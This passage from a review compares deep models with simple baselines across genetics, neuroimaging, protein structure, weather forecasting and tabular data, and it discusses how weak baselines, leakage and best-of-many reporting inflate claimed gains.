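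Maddox and colleagues use a related measure for deep networks and argue that it makes double descent much less mysterious. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) tested the idea on decision trees, boosting and a regression on random features. When the researchers plotted error against the effective number of parameters, the curve had the familiar U shape, with no second fall in error.

A large network doesn't always do badly on a small dataset. *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks* reports that a convolutional network trained on brain scans from only 100 people identified a person's sex correctly 90.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a penalised linear model. The network used whole scans, while the linear model used only summary measurements, so the inputs may explain much of the gap. A convolutional network also applies the same local filters across the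 whole image, which greatly limits how much it can fit chance patterns.

### Effects that mostly add up

A flexible model can reduce bias only if the simple model is biased, and in genetics an additive model often has little bias. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) reviewed evidence from many traits and species in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*. They found that additive effects typically accounted for more than half of the genetic variation, and often nearly all of it, even though genes work together in networks.

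Experiments on yeast also found that genetic interactions usually explain little of the variation in traits. In *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*, Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues (2015) crossed two strains and measured 20 traits in the offspring. Additive effects explained 43% of the variation on average, and interactions between pairs of locations in the genome explained 9%. In another yeast cross, *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* found a significant interaction in 57% of 1,200 tests between pairs of chromosomes, but these interactions explained a median of only 1.5% of the variation. For a few traits, though, additive models left a substantial part of the genetic variation unexplained.

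One reason is that an additive model absorbs part of every interaction. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* gives a formula for the average effect of a gene variant j:

average effect of j = aⱼ + 2 Σ pₖ (aa)ⱼₖ

Here aⱼ is the effect of variant j on its own, pₖ is the frequency of another variant k, and (aa)ⱼₖ is the interaction between j and k. If k is common, most carriers of j also have k, so the interaction looks like an ordinary effect of j.

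Suppose a trait appears only in people who carry two genetic variants, and half the population carries each one, independently of the other. Neither variant has an effect alone, yet the best additive model explains two thirds of the variation in the trait. If only a tenth of people carry each variant, the best additive model explains just 18%.

Dawes gives an example from two psychologists, Yntema and Torgerson, who assigned each of a set of ellipses a value based on its size i, eccentricity j and greyness k. The value was ij + jk + ik, so every term was a product of two inputs. A plain sum of the three inputs still had a correlation of 0.97 with the value, because a higher i, j or k always raised it. A sum fails when the direction of one input's effect depends on another input.

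The evidence from genetics doesn't transfer perfectly to CRISPR experiments. Most natural variants have small effects, and even a curved response looks straight over a small range. CRISPR can change a gene's activity drastically, so the curve can matter more. The additive baseline for pairs also can't account for interactions, because it uses only single perturbations. If neither gene had any effect alone, it would predict no effect for the pair. Its success on the Norman data therefore depends on large interactions being rare there, and they may be more common among other genes or in other cells.

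### Noise hides complicated patterns

Noise can make complicated patterns impossible to use, even when they exist. *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images* (Schulz, Yeo and colleagues, 2020) compared linear models, kernel methods and deep networks as the amount of training data grew. (Kernel methods can fit curves by comparing each new case with the training cases.) The data were photographs of clothing, images of handwritten digits, and brain scans from about 9,300 people. For the scans, the models had to place each person in one of ten groups by age and sex.

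With 8,000 training images of digits, logistic regression was right about 90% of the time, the best kernel method 95.6% and a convolutional network 98.6%. On slices of brain scans, logistic regression scored 36–38% and the convolutional network 35–37%. All the methods kept improving on the brain data as the researchers added scans from more people, but the complex methods did not outperform the simple ones.

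To test whether noise could be the reason, the researchers reduced each digit image to eight numbers and added random noise. The kernel methods' lead over the linear models shrank as the noise increased and disappeared at the highest level. The accuracy curves also came to resemble those for the brain scans. This part of the study did not include deep networks, but the likely mechanism applies to them too. Suppose a U-shaped border separates two classes on a map. If the error in each recorded position is larger than the width of the U, nobody can tell which side of an arm a point came from, and the best border is close to a straight line.

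In *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021) objected that most of these tests gave the deep networks summaries or single slices, so the networks could not learn their own features from the whole brain. When they trained three-dimensional networks on whole maps of grey matter from 10,000 people, the networks scored 58% on the same kind of ten-group task, compared with 51% for the best standard method. Abrol and colleagues also found a coding error behind the earlier study's finding that a three-dimensional network only tied with a linear model at predicting age.

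So noise had not destroyed all the complicated information in the scans. When Abrol and colleagues gave the standard methods the features their network had learned, those methods did about as well as the network. The network's advantage came from extracting better features, which a simple rule could then use. Schulz and colleagues' findings are therefore most relevant when researchers have already reduced their data to a table of measurements, as in many of the tasks where simple models do well.

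### Many models that are nearly as good

Noise also makes it more likely that a simple model is among the best ones. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) studied the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set must include a simpler model. A complicated function often has a simple one close to it, as a slightly bent line is close to a straight one. If the set is large enough to include every model close to a good complicated one, it includes the simple one too.

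In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen and colleagues argue that noise enlarges this set. For example, suppose a complex model is wrong on 5% of cases and a simple one on 10%, and then a clerk enters 20% of the yes-or-no outcomes incorrectly at random. The complex model now appears to be wrong on 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23% of cases, and the simple one on 26%. The gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3, so if the margin is 4 points, the simple model is now in the set. The gap is also harder to detect, because the standard error of the complex model's error rate on 200 test cases has risen from 1.5 points to 3.

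Noise makes complex models overfit, and analysts who notice this when testing on held-out data switch to a simpler kind of model. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, the usual method for choosing a decision tree's depth produced shallower trees. On twelve datasets, the number of trees that performed almost as well as the best one tended to rise with the noise. They acknowledge that the link between noise and a larger set of nearly best models rests mostly on experiments like these, not on tight mathematical bounds. Their main results also concern yes-or-no outcomes scored as right or wrong.

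*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) uses the theory to explain why neural networks dominate some fields and not others. A photograph of a chair practically determines the answer "chair", whereas two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. When Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from very messy records, some from the 1880s, no complex method improved on logistic regression.

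Pretrained networks now lead on many noisy time series, and a transformer was slightly better than logistic regression at predicting surgical complications, so Rudin goes too far when she says that neural networks can't make progress on noisy problems. The theory also doesn't always favour linear models. Rudin calls them too simple for many problems, such as predicting reoffending, where the risk falls with age and then levels off. Her simple models include small decision trees and sums of curves.

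The theory also explains ties between deep and simple models better than it explains cases where the deep model loses. If many models are nearly as good as the best, a deep network could be one of them. When a network does clearly worse than simply predicting an average, as scGPT did on several datasets, the reason must be something else, such as high variance, an unsuitable training objective or pretraining that did not help.

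### Millions of cells from hundreds of perturbations

A dataset can be enormous and still contain few independent cases. Suppose researchers want to estimate the average response to perturbations of a certain kind. They perturb K genes and measure m cells for each. The variance of their estimate is:

τ²/K + σ²/(K × m)

Here τ² is the variance of the true response between perturbations, and σ² is the variance between cells with the same perturbation. With τ² = 1, σ² = 10, 100 perturbations and 1,000 cells for each, the variance of the estimate is 0.0101, almost all of it from the τ² term. If the researchers increase the total to a million cells, the variance falls only to 0.0100 when they measure ten times as many cells per perturbation, but to 0.0010 when they test ten times as many perturbations.

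The same reasoning applies to a model that predicts the effects of unfamiliar genes, because it has to learn how responses differ between genes. Turbine's team made the same point about the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge. Climate emulators face a similar limit, because ClimateBench contains many years and places but few scenarios.

Taking more measurements of each case helps when they are very noisy. *Comparing and scaling fMRI features for brain-behavior prediction* varied the number of people and the time each person spent in the scanner. With short scans, adding people stopped improving predictions of cognition and sex after a certain point. The best accuracy required both the most people and the longest scans.

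### Pretraining that misses the question

Pretraining on ordinary cells may not make up for a shortage of cases, because observing cells does not show what will happen when somebody intervenes. Suppose gene C activates both A and B. In ordinary cells, A and B rise and fall together, so a model trained to fill in hidden expression values learns to predict B from A. If a biologist turns A down, B doesn't change, because C still activates it. The correlation is real but gives the wrong prediction for the experiment, and training on more unperturbed cells would only reinforce it. This may be why pretraining on perturbations helped more than pretraining on ordinary cells.

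Functional MRI records activity in different regions of the brain, and researchers can summarise a recording by the correlation between each pair of regions. *Flattening the Connectome Spectrum* (Marraffini, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) used these correlations in a ridge regression to predict people's cognitive scores. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the real scores, compared with 0.44 for the best of the published foundation models tested. The foundation models were not fine-tuned, and fine-tuning them might have changed the ranking.

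*The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) offers an explanation for one of these models, BrainLM, which was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of recordings. BrainLM's reconstructions kept some of the relationships between pairs of brain regions but lost the patterns among groups of three, which were especially useful for predicting cognition. The version with 650 million parameters lost more of this information than the one with 111 million.

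A better pretraining task can help. Marraffini and colleagues trained a small network to recognise, from a short stretch of a recording, how similar people's brain correlations were over the whole recording. With 100 people and about five minutes of scanning each, the correlation between the network's predictions and cognitive scores was 0.22 higher than for the regression on ordinary brain correlations. With everyone's full hour of data, it was 0.07 lower. They chose when to stop training the network by checking its predictions, which may have slightly inflated its results. Still, pretraining helped most where data was scarcest, as researchers hope it will.

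### What more data would change

More independent cases would reduce variance, which would help flexible models catch up wherever a simple model is biased. They would not help much where effects are additive, because the simple model is already nearly right.

More cases don't easily make up for noisy measurements. Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, added noise to people's recorded ages and then predicted those ages from brain scans. When reliability (which is 1 if repeated measurements rank people identically) was 0.81, a model trained on 652 people explained 15% of the variation. When reliability was 0.49, the model needed about 4,450 people to explain 14%. Better measurements can therefore improve predictions more than thousands of extra participants would. Schulz, Bzdok and colleagues (2024), in *Performance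 reserves in brain-imaging-based phenotype prediction*, estimate that going from 1,000 to a million participants would make predictions of cognition and mental health three to nine times better, but that accuracy would still be low.

More data of the wrong kind can even make a model less useful. In *Brain-age models with lower age prediction accuracy have higher sensitivity*, Schulz, Siegel and Ritter (2025) trained models to predict age from brain scans. Doctors hope to use a brain that looks older than its owner as a sign of disease. Two deep networks predicted age more accurately than ridge regression, but the regression's errors distinguished patients from healthy people better. When the researchers trained the networks on more scans, the networks predicted age better but detected depression worse.

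## Where do deep models clearly win, and what is different there?

Deep models clearly win at predicting protein structures, and they now usually beat the best physics model at forecasting the weather. On small and medium-sized tables of data, where decision trees used to lead, pretrained networks now have the best average scores, though they don't lead on every kind of table. In all three cases, the networks trained on very many examples of the task they later performed.

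### Protein structure

A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a particular shape, and the task is to predict that shape from the sequence. Some early methods simulated the forces between atoms, which takes too much computation even for moderately large proteins. Others started from a template, the known structure of a related protein. Later methods, as *Starting at Go* explains, used evolutionary evidence. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, so researchers can compare related sequences to work out which parts of the chain are close to each other.

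CASP, the contest that inspired the Virtual Cell Challenge, tests such methods every two years. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, contestants typically get three weeks to predict structures that laboratories have not yet released. In 2020, DeepMind entered a neural network called AlphaFold 2. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Across all atoms, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms.

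CASP's main score, GDT_TS, averages the shares of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. For example, shares of 65%, 90%, 97% and 100% give a score of 0.88. AlphaFold 2's average score over 96 targets was 0.88, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*.

By 2020, other groups were also using neural networks to interpret the evolutionary evidence, so AlphaFold's lead over the runner-up doesn't show how much deep learning contributed. The comparison with template-based methods is more informative. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold was considerably more accurate than these methods even when a good template was available.

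AlphaFold also uses templates and related sequences, but it combines them with geometry. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and updates each entry using the entries that connect the pair to a third amino acid, because the three distances must be consistent. For example, if A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. A second part of the network turns the table into positions in space, and the network then feeds these results back in to refine them.

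Deep networks are still the standard method in 2026, and much research has moved on to how proteins bind to other molecules. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, predicts the structures of proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules.

### Weather

Weather models clearly beat simple baselines at forecasting a few days ahead. In *WeatherBench* (2020), three-day forecasts of the temperature about 1.5 km up are typically off by 4.23 °C using persistence, 5.51 °C using the long-run average and 3.50 °C using the average for that week of the year. For rainfall, *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) reports that the neural network GraphCast and the physics model HRES both beat persistence and climatology by wide margins, and differ little from each other. But in *WeatherBench 2* (2023), the skill of probabilistic forecasts falls close to that of climatology after about two weeks.

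The strongest rival is therefore HRES, a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that solves equations for how the atmosphere moves. GraphCast and similar networks instead learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then use that prediction as the input for the next step. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather with HRES on the weather of 2020. All three networks predicted wind speed better than HRES at nearly every forecast range. GraphCast and FuXi also predicted temperature better at most ranges, but Pangu-Weather did not.

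ECMWF's network, AIFS, has been in regular use since 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). In July 2025, ECMWF added a version that produces an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models, but the physics ensemble was better at predicting wind speed near the ground, according to *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

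ECMWF runs AIFS alongside its physics model and upgraded both in May 2026. The networks also depend on physics models, because both ERA5 and the estimate of current conditions from which each forecast starts come partly from one. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a trial of a network that predicts directly from observations.

### Record-breaking weather

Zhang and colleagues found that HRES predicted record heat, cold and wind better than the networks did. They selected the places and times at which the weather in 2020 broke the local record for that month, including 162,751 heat records. On these, HRES had smaller errors than all three networks at almost every forecast range. The networks predicted temperatures too low for heat records, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more.

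But scoring only the records that occurred favours a model that predicts extremes too often. Suppose a day has a 20% chance of reaching 40 °C and will otherwise reach 30 °C. A network that minimises squared error predicts the average, 32 °C. Its expected squared error is 16, compared with 80 for a model that always predicts 40 °C. Yet if only the days that reach 40 °C are scored, the model that always predicts 40 °C does better, because the network's forecast is 8 degrees too low. Zhang and colleagues also selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, and HRES still did better.

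Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, examined the problem further with forecasts for 2022. These are their results for heat records:

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
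| Aurora (a newer network) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records but raised the most false alarms. It scored best on a metric that ignores false alarms. At longer ranges, it scored worse than the networks on a metric that can weight false alarms three times as heavily as misses. The forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, so the ranking depended mainly on which kind of error the metric weighted more.

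A probabilistic forecast can assign probabilities to both 32 °C and 40 °C instead of predicting a single value. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two learned ensembles, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

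A simple correction removed much of the physics model's disadvantage. Wessel and colleagues fitted a linear adjustment at each location, using the ensemble's average and the time of year, and also corrected the ensemble's spread. Only 9–16% of records then lay above the whole ensemble, although the corrected forecasts predicted records too often. Three days ahead, the correction reduced the overall error by 14%, while WeatherNext2's error was 25% lower than the uncorrected ensemble's. More than half of WeatherNext2's apparent advantage could therefore come from correcting systematic errors that a linear model can also correct.

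The learned ensembles still did better than the corrected one on scores that count both misses and false alarms. They also beat the uncorrected ensemble when Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but results were mixed when checked against ERA5. The study covers one year and only temperature, so it doesn't settle whether networks can predict record winds.

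### Tables of data

Many scientific datasets are tables, with a row for each patient or sample and a column for each measurement. Until recently, the best methods for tables were random forests and gradient-boosted trees. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared these tree-based methods with four kinds of neural network on 45 datasets, mostly using up to 10,000 training rows. The tree-based methods did better no matter how much tuning each method received. The researchers had excluded datasets where a linear model did nearly as well as both a network and boosted trees, so their benchmark doesn't show how often a linear model is good enough.

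They gave three reasons for the trees' success:

- **Irregular patterns:** a risk may jump at a certain threshold. Trees can represent jumps easily, while networks tend to learn smooth curves.
- **Useless columns:** tables often contain many columns that say little about the outcome, and these harmed ordinary networks more than trees.
- **Meaningful columns:** a tree splits the data on one column at a time, so it benefits when each column means something. An ordinary network learns about equally well if someone replaces height and weight with mixtures of the two, which means it gains little from having the original columns.

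TabPFN, a transformer for tables, overcomes much of this through pretraining, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. A program generates a random network of causes and effects, with links that include smooth curves, sudden jumps and noise. It passes random numbers through the network and records some of the results as columns and one as the outcome. The program then hides the outcome in some rows, and the transformer learns to predict it from the other rows. Pretraining uses about 100 million such tables.

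To use TabPFN on a real table, a researcher gives it the rows with known outcomes and the rows to predict. It predicts all the missing outcomes in one pass, without changing any weights. In effect, it approximates an average over the rules that could have produced the table:

prediction = Σ P(rule | known rows) × (prediction from that rule)

If two rules were equally common in pretraining, and the known rows are four times as probable under the first rule as under the second, the rules get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If they predict 10 and 5, the combined prediction is 9. With few rows, many rules remain plausible, and averaging their predictions reduces the risk of fitting a chance pattern.

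Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 datasets with up to 10,000 rows. On classification tasks, its normalized AUC was 0.939 without tuning, compared with 0.822 for the tree method CatBoost after up to four hours of tuning. Normalizing sets the worst method on each dataset to 0 and the best to 1, so it can make small differences look large. If the methods' AUCs on a dataset ranged from 0.90 to 0.92, a normalized gap of 0.117 would be an AUC difference of about 0.002.

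### Where the table models stand now

The main public ranking is TabArena (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which started with 51 datasets chosen from 1,053. Two of the researchers also helped develop TabPFN, and one is affiliated with Prior Labs, a company that develops such models. TabArena uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means an expected win on 91% of datasets. In 2025, TabPFN led on small datasets, while boosted trees remained strong overall.

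Pretrained networks have since extended their lead. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied the ranking for small datasets in June 2026, puts the best tree method 253 Elo points behind TabPFN-3, which corresponds to TabPFN-3 beating it about 81% of the time. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developers' report on the next version, gives that version 1,866 points on all 51 datasets, compared with 1,631 for TabPFN-3. In November, Kong (2026) reported in *Mitra-v2* that Amazon's new network leads among single models. Elo measures how often a model wins but not by how much, so a large lead can come from many small improvements.

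TabArena also leaves out some common kinds of data. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets and found that pretrained networks did well on tables with up to 100,000 rows. Trees and ordinary neural networks still dominated on larger tables and on grouped data, such as several rows per patient.

Results in medicine are mixed. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) found that pretrained networks were the strongest family of models on 94 biomedical datasets, but trees and well-tuned ordinary networks were highly competitive. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports no advantage for pretrained networks. TabPFN takes seconds to run, so it is worth trying on a hospital's small table, but it may do no better than the hospital's existing model.

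### Five differences from the failures

The next table compares these successes with the deep models that failed to predict the effects of gene perturbations.

| | Gene perturbations | Protein structure | Weather | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent examples | Often only hundreds of perturbations | About 100,000 known structures | Decades of global weather | About 100 million artificial tables, but often few real rows |
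| Noise | High | Low | Low at first, then grows | Often high |
| Known structure built in | Varies, from little to gene networks | Geometry and evolution | Little physics in the networks, much in their data | No subject knowledge |
| Match between pretraining and task | Often poor | Close | Close | Close |
| Quality of the test | Misleading metrics at first | Blind contest | Daily comparison with real weather | Public benchmarks, often run by developers |

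The number of examples is harder to count for weather than for proteins. ERA5 contains about 57,000 global maps at six-hour intervals from 1979 to 2017, but consecutive maps are very similar. Each map, though, contains many local examples of how weather develops, because air obeys the same physics everywhere.

Built-in knowledge matters for AlphaFold, and it also helped the newer perturbation models that use gene databases. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the weather networks they tested contain no explicit physical laws. These networks had enough data to learn much of the weather's behaviour without being given those laws, though a physics model helped produce the data.

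A good test shows developers which changes improve a model, although it does not make the model accurate by itself. Developers of protein structure models had such a test in CASP for over two decades, while developers of perturbation models had to rely on metrics that gave good scores to predictions of an average.

TabPFN doesn't fit this comparison neatly. A real table may have only a few hundred noisy rows, and TabPFN's pretraining included no medicine or chemistry, so in these respects it resembles the cases where deep models fail. Counting the artificial tables from its pretraining as examples would make it fit, but then the millions of cells in scGPT's pretraining should count too. The difference is that TabPFN was pretrained to predict outcomes from a table, while scGPT was pretrained to fill in gene expression in ordinary cells. This suggests that the match between pretraining and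 task matters more than the amount of data.

Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave a leading language model the training and test rows in a single prompt, without tools. Its accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, while the accuracy of eight other methods stayed level or improved. Pretraining on text may be a poor match for tabular prediction, though Czarnecki says the mechanism is still unknown.

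Training a deep model directly on its task doesn't guarantee that it will beat a baseline when the relationship is simple. The aftershock network was trained this way, but a regression with two parameters did just as well.

These five points explain the results after the fact, and they come from only a few well-known successes and failures, so other explanations could fit equally well. The evidence is stronger where researchers changed one factor and kept the rest the same. For example, the climate network overtook pattern scaling on rainfall when Lütjens and colleagues reduced the noise in its training data. To test the five points, researchers could rate new tasks on them before anyone trains a deep model, then check whether the ratings predict which method wins.

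## How do studies come to report gains that a fair comparison removes?

Most gains that disappear in a fair comparison arise because researchers compare their model with a weak baseline, tune their own model but not the baseline, let information about the test answers into training, or report the best of many attempts. All four can be honest mistakes, and their effect can be large. In clinical research, for example, machine learning outperformed regression on average only in the comparisons with a risk of bias.

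### Racing against a slow rival

Engineers describe moving air and water with partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes over time to how it varies across space. Computers solve these equations approximately, usually on a grid of points, and many researchers have trained neural networks to do it faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed this research and set two rules for a fair comparison:

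- **Equal accuracy or equal runtime:** researchers should compare the speed of two methods that are equally accurate, or the accuracy of two methods that take equally long.
- **An efficient rival:** the standard method should be one of the fastest available for that equation.

The first rule matters because a standard solver can also give up accuracy for speed. Suppose a solver for a two-dimensional flow uses a grid of 64 × 64 points. On an 8 × 8 grid it has 64 times fewer points and can typically take time steps eight times as long, so it does 512 times less work. As McGreivy and Hakim point out, comparing runs at different accuracies could make a method appear hundreds of times faster than itself. If researchers compare a less accurate neural network with the solver on the fine grid, they may report a huge gain that the solver could have matched on the coarse grid.

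Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule for fair comparison. About 40 broke the first rule and 25 broke the second, with some breaking both. Fourteen papers made a fair comparison, and the other two were doubtful. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the neural network did worse in seven. The most-cited paper had reported a network about 1,000 times faster than a standard solver, but the network was only 7 times faster than a better solver on a coarser grid. The second most-cited paper had reported a network 24 times faster, but in the repeated comparison it was 10 times slower.

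Seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field, because the researchers mainly chose highly cited papers on simple problems. The 79% depends on their judgement of each paper, though they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure.

### Rivals that nobody tuned

A good baseline can also lose because nobody tuned its settings. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 deep learning methods from leading conferences for recommender systems, which predict what a person will want to read, watch or buy. They could reproduce the results of only seven. They compared these seven with simple methods that they had tuned by trying 35 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. Six of the seven deep learning methods often lost to the simple ones. The seventh clearly beat them, but it did not consistently beat a well-tuned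 linear method.

One of the simple methods recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen. If the data record only whether each person chose an item, the similarity of two items is:

similarity = (people who chose both) / (√(people who chose the first × people who chose the second) + h)

The setting h reduces the similarity of items that few people have chosen. When h is 0, two articles that only the same one person chose have a similarity of 1, as do two articles that the same hundred people chose, even though the first match may be a coincidence. When h is 10, the similarities are 1/11, or 0.09, and 100/110, or 0.91.

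The original paper on CMN, one of the networks, compared it with this method without h and did not report how the rival methods were tuned. CMN scored higher on every measure. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the simple method and repeated the test, which hides one of each person's choices and checks whether it appears among the top five recommendations. On data from CiteULike, a site for sharing academic papers, the simple method succeeded for 81.2% of people, CMN for 80.7%, and another simple method for 82.3%. On data from Epinions, a product review site, recommending the most popular items to everyone, which the original paper had not tried, succeeded for 54.3% of people, compared with 42.0% for CMN.

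Some of these differences are small, but they are enough to remove the claimed advantage. The networks used the settings that their developers had reported as best, so they were not at a disadvantage. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a larger follow-up, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

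A weak comparison can also mislead later researchers. Suppose a tuned simple method scores 0.82 and three successive new networks score 0.76, 0.78 and 0.80. Each network looks like an improvement if its developers compare it only with earlier networks, but all three score below the simple method.

### Test answers that leak into training

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that described errors in their own fields. Together, these papers had found leakage in 294 studies across 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types:

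- **No test set:** researchers test the model on its training data.
- **Shared preparation:** they process all the data together before dividing them, for example by filling in missing values.
- **Shared choice of inputs:** they use the test cases to help decide which inputs to keep.
- **Duplicates:** the same case appears in both training and test data.
- **Illegitimate inputs:** an input gives away the answer. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether people took drugs for it.
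- **Data from the future:** the model trains on data from later than the events it has to predict.
- **Related cases:** for example, different images of the same patient appear in training and test data.
- **An unrepresentative test set:** for example, researchers leave out borderline cases of autism, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

The count of 294 studies is a minimum, because most of the reviews checked only each study's text and not its code. It doesn't show how common leakage is, since the studies are not a representative sample.

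Kapoor and Narayanan also examined predictions of civil war, where researchers believed that complex models were far better than logistic regression. The complex models were mainly random forests and boosted trees, not deep networks. Of the twelve papers that had shared all their code and data, four contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models were better.

Three of the four papers had mishandled missing values. Economic figures are missing for some countries and years, so researchers fill the gaps with estimates. If they fill in training and test data together, the estimates can carry information from one to the other. The fourth paper used inputs that stood in for the outcome itself. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the remaining one, their lead in AUC fell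 from 0.14 to 0.01.

Leakage raised the scores of the simple models too, but the complex ones fitted the false patterns more easily. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) say in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, an earlier version of the study, that nobody could have found any of these errors just by reading the papers.

*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) reports similarly large effects from two other types of leakage in tests for Parkinson's disease. When the researchers divided voice recordings at random, the same person could appear in both training and test data, and the AUC was 0.892. It fell to 0.693 when they kept each person's recordings in the same set. A model can score well on a random split partly by recognising voices, which doesn't help with new patients.

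The researchers selected 50 blood test measurements that seemed related to the disease. The AUC was 0.998 when they used data from all participants for the selection, but 0.711 when they used only the training participants. With many candidates and few people, some measurements will match the diagnoses by chance. If the selection includes data from the test participants, those chance matches will also appear in the test.

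### Test molecules with near-twins

Leakage is harder to spot when test cases closely resemble training cases but aren't identical to them. Drug designers want to predict how strongly a small molecule will bind to a protein. Many deep models for this task were trained on a database called PDBbind and tested on a benchmark called CASF. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared the two collections by protein shape, molecule structure and how the molecule sits in the protein. They found that 49% of the test cases had a close match in the training data, usually with a similar binding strength.

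To see how far copying could get, they predicted each test case by averaging the five most similar training cases. This gave a correlation of 0.716 with the measured binding strengths, and its error was competitive with those of some published deep models. They then removed the training cases that resembled test cases, along with some that were too similar to one another, and retrained the models. The errors below are on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means wrong by a factor of ten:

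| Method | Original training data | Cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar cases | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Pafnucy (a deep model from 2018) | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS (Graber and colleagues' own deep model) | 1.223 | 1.308 |

Pafnucy's typical error grew from a factor of about 11 to about 30, and its lead over the simple average shrank by about two thirds. But GEMS's lead grew slightly, so a fair comparison does not always shrink a deep model's lead. GenScore, another deep model, lost much less accuracy than Pafnucy.

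The smaller training set alone is unlikely to explain why the models did worse, because the cleaning removed only about 12% of the cases. On the half of the test cases that had never had a close match in the training data, GEMS's error fell from 1.483 to 1.367 after the cleaning.

GEMS did badly at first on the cleaned data, and Graber and colleagues changed its design substantially before it reached this score. If they used the benchmark to decide which changes to keep, the final score is probably somewhat too good, even without leakage in training.

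### Reporting the best of many attempts

Chance affects every test score, and it usually inflates the best of many scores by a lot. Suppose 25 models are all useless, so each has a true AUC of 0.50, but their measured AUCs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.07. The highest of the 25 will be about 0.64 on average. A researcher who reports only that score will seem to have found a useful signal.

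This happens in research on detecting depression from recorded speech. The usual method feeds the output of one layer of a network pretrained on speech into a simple classifier. Researchers often try every layer and report the best. *Best of 25 Is Not a Result* (Maier, 2026) describes a study by Pérez-Toro, Gimeno-Gómez and Rückert that measured how this affects the scores.

In a test of five networks on English clinical interviews, choosing the best of 25 layers on the same data used for the reported score raised the AUC by 0.07 on average, compared with choosing the layer on separate data. The difference was largest for wav2vec2, whose AUC was 0.65 when the layer was chosen on the same data and 0.56 when it was chosen on separate data. An AUC of 0.65 would suggest a useful signal, but 0.56 is only slightly better than guessing.

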